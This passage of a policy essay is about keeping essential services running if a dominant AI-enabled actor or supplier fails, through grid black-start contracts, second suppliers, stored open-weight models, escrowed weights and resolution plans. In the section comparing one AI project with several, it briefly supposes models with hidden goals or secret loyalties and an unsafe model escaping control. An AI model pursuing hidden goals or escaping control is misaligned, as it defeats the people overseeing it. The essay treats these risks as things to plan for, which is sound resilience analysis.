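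Hospitals and pumping stations need their own power for the hours or days before the grid returns. After the Iberian blackout, Portugal set out 31 measures costing €400 million, part of which consumers will pay through their bills, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Portugal to invest €400 million into grid and BESS after Iberian blackout* (2025). The government also expects to spend €25 million on trial batteries and renewable power for places such as health units, care homes and fire stations.

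Independent sources of information need protection against both sudden and gradual failures. During the blackout, phone networks faltered and many people turned to battery and car radios, so a broadcaster with its own generators was useful. When a dominant actor is still in charge but doing badly, an auditor with its own staff and a legal right to see the records is more useful, like the auditors who criticised South Korea's data centre before it burned. These institutions are inexpensive, but their work annoys the people who set their budgets.

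### Why armed forces are different

A backup army is riskier than a backup tax office because it has weapons and commanders with their own ambitions. Rulers have often built second forces anyway, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, because they feared that the regular army would overthrow them. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice in 110 countries over about 50 years, in the article *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) and the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020).

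De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where a ruler had parallel forces, because plotters had to overcome armed units outside the army's control. But these forces did not discourage officers from trying. Coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, which she attributes to resentment among regular soldiers who saw a rival take their money and standing. Parallel forces also made a failed or disputed coup more likely to grow into a civil war, since each side could keep fighting.

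The timing may have another explanation, because a ruler who already expects a coup has a reason to create a guard. The risk of escalation is harder to dismiss. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir turned militias from Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, partly as a counterweight to the army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and jointly seized power from civilians in 2021. They then quarrelled over how soon the Rapid Support Forces should merge into the army, and in April 2023 they went to war in the capital.

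Neither Sudanese commander recognised an authority above both of them. Two AI-run armies answering to different officials would have the same problem, possibly with less warning, because their commanders wouldn't need weeks to persuade troops to fight. A parallel force is therefore the wrong backup for a dominant actor's army.

A country needs more than one person who can lawfully take command, and more than one unit that will obey. Locally run police forces meet part of this need, as long as they answer to the same courts. So does the American National Guard, which state governors normally command and the president can call into federal service. This arrangement can cause conflict, as in June 2025, when President Trump took control of California's Guard against the governor's wishes and California sued. But both sides claimed authority under the same constitution, so they argued the dispute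 in court.

If machines do the fighting, the backup has to cover the command codes too. A law could name the offices that receive the codes if the commander dies or breaks the law, and could require two of three offices to approve any transfer. The approval requirement might slow a justified response to an attack, and generals will reasonably object to that.

### Is it worth the money?

Black-start contracts offer some of the best figures on the price of readiness. Britain's grid operator spent £48.95 million on them in the year to March 2019, according to Miller (2019), in *Black Start Allowed Revenue Report*. That is about 75 pence per person. Britain's economy produced about £6 billion a day at the time. If the contracts shortened a national blackout by just one day, they would pay for themselves as long as the yearly chance of such a blackout was above

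£49 million / £6 billion ≈ 0.8%

or about once in 120 years. UKERC quotes an estimate that one or two major power failures hit a large region or a whole country somewhere in the world every year. Spread over nearly 200 countries, that is between 0.5% and 1% per country. Britain's grid is probably safer than average, and a blackout would not stop all work. On the other hand, with no restart plants at all, the lights might stay off for much longer than one extra day.

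This calculation shows that paying a little each year to prepare for a rare disaster can make sense. We can't use it to decide how much to spend on spare pension offices, because nobody has a comparable rate for the failure of a dominant AI-enabled actor. If Jackson is right that careful countries can overtake the winner of the AI race, part of that spending is an investment.

More backups do not always help. ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function* reports that Portugal's prime minister called two black-start plants, which can restart the grid, "insufficient" within a day of the blackout, and the country now keeps four. The grid operator had planned to keep two, according to Portugal's news agency, Lusa (2026). The head of the renewable energy association objected that more black-start plants might not solve the problem, since a badly coordinated recovery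 can fail (Lusa, 2026).

### Backups that exist only on paper

Britain's restart contracts are stricter than Spain's voltage rules were. A plant receives payments for being available and must return some of the money if it is available less than the contract requires. A similar rule for a backup pension office would make its budget depend on passing a drill.

Testing costs little compared with the services being tested. In one year, British restart services cost £57.7 million, of which the grid operator, now called NESO, spent £0.19 million, or about a third of 1%, on tests. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel recommended a black-start test, preferably every three years, after the Iberian investigation. Public offices lose staff faster than power stations lose turbines, so they would need to practise more often, probably every year.

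A good drill includes failures the planners did not expect. Spain's automatic customer cut-offs were a sensible defence against a power shortage, but the grid failed because voltage was too high. A ministry that rehearses only cyberattacks might find that its emergency plan relies on advice from the AI system that has gone wrong.

Officials could also abuse the idea by calling any office facing closure a backup, and its staff and suppliers will support the claim. A government can reduce this risk by paying for an ability instead of an organisation. NESO's *Restoration Services* invites bids from a range of power plants and from high-voltage links. A pensions ministry could similarly open a contract to anyone able to pay last month's pensions within five days without the main system, such as a regional office, a post office network or a bank. The winner would lose the contract if it failed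 two drills in a row. This wouldn't work for courts, which have to be neutral and permanent, so some inefficiency there is worth accepting.

### What if the dominant actor abolishes them?

A ruler who controls parliament and the police can shut down every backup in this list. Federalism, which Landau valued as insurance, failed this way in Germany, where the states had their own parliaments and governments before 1933. Hitler appointed governors over them within months of taking office and abolished their parliaments in January 1934, a year after he came to power.

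Article 79 of West Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would end the country's division into states, no matter how large the majority voting for it. Such a clause can't physically stop a dictator, but it makes an attack on the federal structure obvious and gives judges, officers and foreign governments a clear legal reason to refuse to cooperate. That protection weakens as AI replaces the people who might refuse.

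Several practical measures slow the abolition of a backup institution. Revenue that it collects itself is harder to cut off than a grant, and a domestic decree can't reach a copy of its records in another country. Giving it some ordinary work helps too, because an institution that people use every week has more defenders than one kept only for emergencies. A ban on closing any essential office until its replacement has run alone for a year would force a public argument before the old staff leave.

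All of these backups have to be in place while courts and legislatures can still say no to the dominant actor, but even partial success is useful. The Nazis took away the German states' power but left much of their administration in place, and the Americans had a state government working again in Bavaria within weeks of the 1945 surrender.

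## What backups does the AI supply itself need?

A regional tax office with its own staff, money and records may still be useless as a backup if it runs on the same AI as the office it replaces. That AI depends on a developer to train the model, a cloud company to run it in data centres, and chip makers to provide the processors. The service can stop if any of these suppliers fails or if a government forbids one of them to serve a customer.

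### Where the chain is narrow

A few companies make the strongest models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia designs most of the processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can also cut off supply, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its export order made two Claude models unavailable worldwide.

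British finance has some of the best recent figures on this dependence. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys it has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), gives these numbers:

- Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important.
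- Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.
- Only 24% of firms say they understand these outside systems well, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

The survey figures are a rough guide because they come from about 100 firms reporting on themselves. Although 80% of the firms use AI agents, only 2% give them much autonomy, so people could probably still do much of the work for a while if the AI failed.

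Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and other infrastructure now depend on each other. AI helps to run the electricity grid, and AI data centres need electricity, water and telephone lines. This could make a blackout harder to end. If a grid operator needed AI to plan the restart, and the data centre needed the grid, neither could restart first. Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to act soon, before changing course becomes too expensive.

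ARI (2026), an advocacy group, has assessed AI infrastructure against the US government's criteria for critical infrastructure. These include whether a disruption would be debilitating and whether existing rules manage the risks across the whole sector. Official status as critical infrastructure would help companies and agencies coordinate, but it would not create a second supplier.

### How separate choices produce one shared fault

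Suppose ten banks each choose between two AI models. Model A has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and model B has a 1.2% chance. Each bank sensibly chooses A, so there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. If five of them had chosen B, and the two models' faults were independent, that chance would be 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. The chance that some banks failed would rise to about 2.2%, but their customers could use the other banks. No single bank has a reason to choose B, because it would bear the extra risk itself while the whole country benefited.

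Something like this happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Each customer had bought the software separately. The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) puts the banking sector's losses at $1.15 billion.

Shared AI faults can be harder to find than this one was. *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that AI often arrives inside another company's product, and a bank may therefore not know which model it uses. A model can also get worse without stopping. In the paper's example, a lender starts to serve a new type of customer. Its credit model still answers every application on time, and monitoring shows that the service is available, but the model's decisions become steadily less accurate. If many lenders used that model, they could all be making the same kinds of bad loans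 with no outage to warn them.

### Britain's rules for critical third parties

Britain has begun to supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026), the regime comes from a 2023 law that lets the Treasury designate companies as "critical third parties" after consulting them and the financial regulators. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then jointly oversee the services from those companies that matter to finance.

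The regulators' rules require a designated company to map what each of these services depends on, test whether it can survive a severe disruption, and report serious incidents. The company must also prepare for the end of a service, including how customers would get their data back and move to another provider. This last duty is the closest the rules come to planning for recovery.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added five financial technology and data suppliers on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine mainly develops AI models. A parliamentary committee has said that the government may need to consider designating AI firms too (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers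 under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).

Regulators can use the regime to identify a shared dependence that no single bank can see, which is an advance. But it covers only particular services, and each bank remains responsible for its own suppliers. It can make a supplier more resilient without giving anyone an alternative. It also applies only to finance, so a pension office or hospital that uses the same model gets no equivalent protection.

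### A contract with a second supplier

An office can pay two AI developers and build its software to switch between them. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends placing a layer of software between the office's programs and the model, and avoiding features that only one supplier offers. The paper also sorts uses of AI by what would happen if the model disappeared. Some uses could move to another model, some could fall back on staff or simple rules, and some have no fallback. A bank's customer-service assistant belongs in the second group as long as the bank keeps a call centre large enough to take over. The bank will be tempted to shrink the call centre, because the assistant makes most of the staff there look unnecessary.

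The second supplier might also lack room for everyone who needs it. Suppose n equally large suppliers each use a share u of their capacity, and one of them fails. The others can take on this share of its work:

(n − 1) × (1 − u) / u

If two suppliers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other could absorb only a quarter of its work. With five such suppliers, the remaining four could absorb all of it. Hospitals and benefits offices therefore need contracts that reserve capacity for them in an emergency and let the supplier interrupt less urgent customers, much as grid operators disconnect some users to keep the power on for the rest.

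Contracts with two suppliers also give little protection against a fault in a cloud company, chip design or training method that both use. They do not help if one government has power over both suppliers.

### Open-weight models held ready

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that has stored a copy can run it on its own computers, and the maker can't switch it off. The government can also train the model further on its own pension rules.

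By December 2026 this was a serious option. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

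A tax office could tolerate a delay of three to six months, since it mostly needs a model that applies known rules reliably. The same delay would be more dangerous for an agency defending its computers against attackers who use the newest models. The gap is an average across tests, so an open-weight model may be much weaker at a particular job. An office would have to test the model on its own cases to find out.

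Open-weight models need chips, electricity and engineers, and their users have to find and fix faults themselves. Anyone can download them and remove the safeguards that stop them from helping criminals. Western governments may also hesitate to put a Chinese model into their tax systems. A larger problem is that the three-month gap exists in a market with many competitors. A dominant AI-enabled actor might be years ahead, or might persuade or compel others to stop publishing their models. Copies downloaded before then would still work, so they are worth storing now, but they would fall further behind every year.

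### Public computers and deposited copies

A government needs somewhere to run its stored model. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia processors. At an invented speed of one pension claim per processor per minute, it could decide nearly eight million claims a day. The minimum work of a state might therefore fit on a modest public computer.

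Such a computer can do research in normal times, with an agreement that essential services take it over in an emergency. The regular work pays for its staff and exposes faults. Like a backup pension office, it would also need a yearly live test. Its chips go out of date within several years. Most public AI computers also use the same make of processor as the commercial data centres, so a public computer would offer little protection against a flaw in the chips, though it would protect a country well against a bankrupt developer or a foreign ban on a model.

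Closed models could have backups too. Software companies have long deposited their source code with a neutral trustee, who releases it to customers if the company stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit its model weights, the numbers that training produces, in the same way. The trustee would also need the software and instructions for running the model, and a reserved set of suitable chips. It would have to run the model from time to time to check that the deposit was complete, and replace the copy when a new version came out.

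The agreement has to define what releases the weights. American bankruptcy law often cancels contract terms that take effect only because a company has gone bankrupt, so a better trigger is the service stopping for a set number of days. The deposit also gives thieves another target. A ban on using the model anywhere would also bind the trustee, unless the trustee was outside the reach of whoever imposed it. Even then, other countries might not want to defy it.

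### Powers to keep a service running

In an ordinary insolvency, an administrator works for the people who are owed money. Britain has special procedures for essential industries, in which the administrator's main duty is to keep the service going. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, it had about 1.7 million customers. A court appointed special administrators, and the government lent them the money to buy gas and electricity. Customers' homes stayed connected throughout, and Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022.

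Lawmakers could write a similar procedure for AI companies whose models run hospitals or benefits systems. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets American presidents make companies fill government orders ahead of others. Such powers apply only where a country's courts have jurisdiction, so a British administrator could take over an American developer's London office and find no model weights there. Engineers could also resign, since a law that keeps a company open can't make people work for it.

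A government that can use emergency powers to seize an AI company and keep hospitals running could also use them to become the dominant actor. The law should therefore let only a court start a takeover, limit it to named services, and end it on a fixed date.

### Planning the end of an AI company

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's spending. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI withdrew the idea. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from merely seeming too important to fail, because investors feel safer and politicians hesitate to stop supporting AI.

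Leicht doubts that a bailout would come. Governments rescue companies that employ many voters or have strategic value. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make AI look less valuable. Other companies could put its data centres and staff to use, and AI is unpopular. These arguments are convincing for a company whose customers could go elsewhere, but weaker for one that runs a country's tax system, because the country can't wait for other companies to absorb the data centres. Leicht's own historical comparison is the East India Company, which ruled Bengal when it ran out of money in the 1770s. Parliament rescued it in return for some control over it.

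Banks posed the same problem after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008. Governments saved other banks with public money, partly because nobody knew how to close one without stopping payments. Regulators now prepare resolution plans, which set out in advance how to wind up a failing bank while its essential services continue:

1. The bank and its regulator list the services that customers couldn't lose for even a few days, such as deposits and payments.
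2. They trace the staff, software and contracts behind each service, and arrange for these to carry on if the rest of the bank closes. Suppliers agree not to leave merely because the bank is being wound up.
3. The bank issues debt that the regulator can later cancel or turn into shares, so that investors bear the losses.
4. When the bank is failing, the regulator takes control from its directors, usually over a weekend.
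5. The regulator uses that debt to rebuild the bank's capital, sells the business, or moves it into a temporary "bridge" bank.
6. The central bank lends cash if necessary, and the regulator sells or closes what remains.

Bank resolution has a mixed record so far. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. Six days later, the Swiss authorities set aside their resolution plan for the much larger Credit Suisse and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees.

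Only parts of this procedure would work for an AI company.

| Part of the plan | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Deposits and payments | Models behind public services, if the company knows which customers use them |
| What the services need | Staff, software, legal entities | Weights, engineers, chips, cloud contracts, licences |
| Who bears the losses | Holders of debt that regulators can cancel | No equivalent debt yet |
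| Who takes control | A resolution authority | Usually the directors, under a bankruptcy court |
| Who could buy the business | Many other banks | A few rivals with enough chips |

Selling the company to a rival would keep the service going, but it would make the AI supply more concentrated. A bridge company under public control would avoid that for a time.

Funding a failed AI company also differs from funding a failed bank. A failing bank has lost money on its loans, and cancelling its debts repairs much of the damage. An AI company that loses money every month still needs cash after its debts are cancelled. However, much of its spending goes on developing the next model, and a resolution authority could stop that. In a hypothetical example, a company with $20 billion a year in revenue spends $10 billion running its existing models and $25 billion on research and training, so it loses $15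 billion a year. If it stopped research and training, it would have $10 billion a year left before lease and debt payments. If the essential services used a tenth of its running capacity, keeping them going for six months would cost $0.5 billion. A regulator could require the company to set that sum aside in an account that its creditors can't touch.

The surplus would shrink as customers left for newer models, so this arrangement would only give offices time to switch supplier. It would not help if the model had a dangerous fault, because nobody should keep running such a model.

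### The sale of Character.AI

The American law firm Morgan Lewis warned in June 2026, in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, that it was unclear what a bankrupt AI company owns and can transfer. Its code may be mixed with data, software and model weights that belong to others. US courts also disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep using a licence that it has no right to transfer. Some allow it, while others, including those in Delaware, may require the licensor's consent.

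Character.AI, which lets people chat with artificial characters, tested the process four months later, when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the company's platform, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. A second bidder stands ready in case the main sale falls through. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

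The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes 21 million user accounts. If the sale goes through, the bankrupt AI service will have changed hands in about 11 weeks with its models intact. This suggests that model weights can survive a bankruptcy if someone wants to buy them.

Users had less protection than the business did. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price. The contract required a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without further consent. The company's promises about privacy and age checks would lapse on completion, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after the sale. *Character.ai sale contract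 omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier draft left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted. Character.AI says that under-18s' accounts will not transfer.

If the bankrupt company had been running a benefits system, a buyer on those terms could have received every claimant's file while owing the claimants few duties. A resolution plan for AI companies would need to set these duties in advance, because during an auction the company's creditors want the highest price and a cautious buyer wants the fewest obligations. Character.AI is also an easy case because its models were affordable to run and nobody depended on it for essential payments such as pensions.

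### One AI project or several?

All these remedies work only if someone else can supply AI. Some people would rather have a single well-guarded project develop the most advanced systems, at least among Western countries, and think that having several competing projects is the danger.

Part of their case is that companies may skip safety tests if they fear losing to a competitor, and a single project would have no Western competitor to fear. It would also leave fewer copies of dangerous models to guard, and a government could protect it with its best security. Another argument is that every project is a separate chance of building an AI that pursues harmful goals. If each of five independent projects had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 23%. But the projects would not be independent if they used similar methods. In the extreme case, either all five projects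 would build such an AI or none would, and the chance would stay at 5%. Similarity between rival models therefore makes them poor backups for one another but also reduces the extra danger from having several.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most careful comparison of one project with several, finds the arguments for a single project less clear than they look. A merged American project might have a longer lead over China, which would let it slow down, or China might respond by speeding up. Rival projects can compete to look safer and can check one another's systems. A single project would have better security but would attract more determined thieves, and if it grew large enough, it could also give them more ways in.

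Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, and few independent experts could detect a secret loyalty in its models. The project would also be closely tied to the US government, leaving fewer centres of power. Rules could require it to share its systems, but it would be easier to drop those rules than to escape competition. Forethought tentatively judges that a single project would be harmful on balance, and warns against being confident that one would be good.

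That comparison is mostly about preventing disasters. If we also consider recovery, the case for having several projects is stronger for some failures and weaker for others.

| What goes wrong | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| The project stops | Nobody else has a current model or a team that knows how to build one | Customers move, if others have spare capacity |
| Its models give bad advice | Few outsiders can tell | Rivals' models offer a comparison |
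| Thieves steal the weights | One heavily guarded target | More targets, probably less well guarded |
| An unsafe model escapes control | Less pressure to hurry its release | More chances of it happening, but other teams may be able to help |

Having several AI projects protects best against a supplier's ordinary failures. A single project may be better if the main danger is an event from which nobody could recover, because backups could not help afterward. People who think such an event is likely therefore have a coherent reason to accept a single point of failure. They would also have to believe that the project's owners would remain accountable, and Forethought's objection is strongest on that point.

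One proposal combines a single developer with several suppliers. A closely watched project would train the basic models, and private companies would adapt and sell them. The project couldn't sell services itself, so it would gain less power. If it stopped, the companies would still have working copies, but nobody else would be training the next model. A fault in the basic model would also reach every company. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers having several countries develop AGI together. That might protect each member from being cut off by a single government, but only if each kept its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it.

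Joint oversight is a more modest alternative, in which competing companies would continue under the same inspectors, security rules and limits on dangerous training. This would reduce the pressure to race and keep several suppliers in business. For recovery, it looks like the best of the compromises, provided that inspectors check whether companies rely on the same clouds, chips and training methods, as well as checking for unsafe models. However, a government would have to enforce the rules against companies it increasingly relies on, and rival countries may not follow them.

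### Investing in everything around the AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for putting more effort into society's ability to cope with AI, whoever builds it. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they think plans that depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and urged society to prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

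Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of change will depend more on institutions than on AI's abilities. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they criticise people who would simply protect present arrangements from AI. On this view, a ministry could use AI to redesign the pension office while keeping a smaller team that can still run it.

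If they are right that models will stay widely available, substitutes for any one supplier will be fairly easy to find, and a dominant actor is less likely to emerge. The open-weight models of late 2026 support this view for now. If instead one developer moves far ahead, the investments they recommend would become more important but harder to make, because the leader could offer every ministry a cheaper and better service than the ministry's own.

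Building resilience is also politically easier than choosing between one AI project and several. A second supplier, a tested public computer and a staffed pension office are useful under either arrangement and during ordinary outages. Governments can pay for them without first settling how fast AI will improve.
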